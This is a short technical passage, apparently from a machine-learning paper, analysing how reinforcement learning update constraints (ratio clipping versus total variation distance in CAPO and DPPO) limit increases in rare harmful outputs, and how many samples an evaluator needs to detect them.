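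A stable run can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. The main CAPO experiments had no penalty for moving away from the original model, so small changes could accumulate over 100 updates. None of these methods includes a separate safety cost like the one in Constrained Policy Optimization.

Replacing the ratio with total variation distance could weaken a limit on rare harmful behaviour. Suppose a certain first token leads to a dangerous answer, and an update raises its probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The ratio is 100, so if the token appeared in the batch with a positive advantage, clipping would remove the incentive to raise its probability this much in one update. The total variation distance is only about 0.001, so DPPO would allow the update if its limit were higher than that. Clipping would not prevent the same change over many updates, because 26 updates that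 each raise the probability by 20% have the same effect. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.
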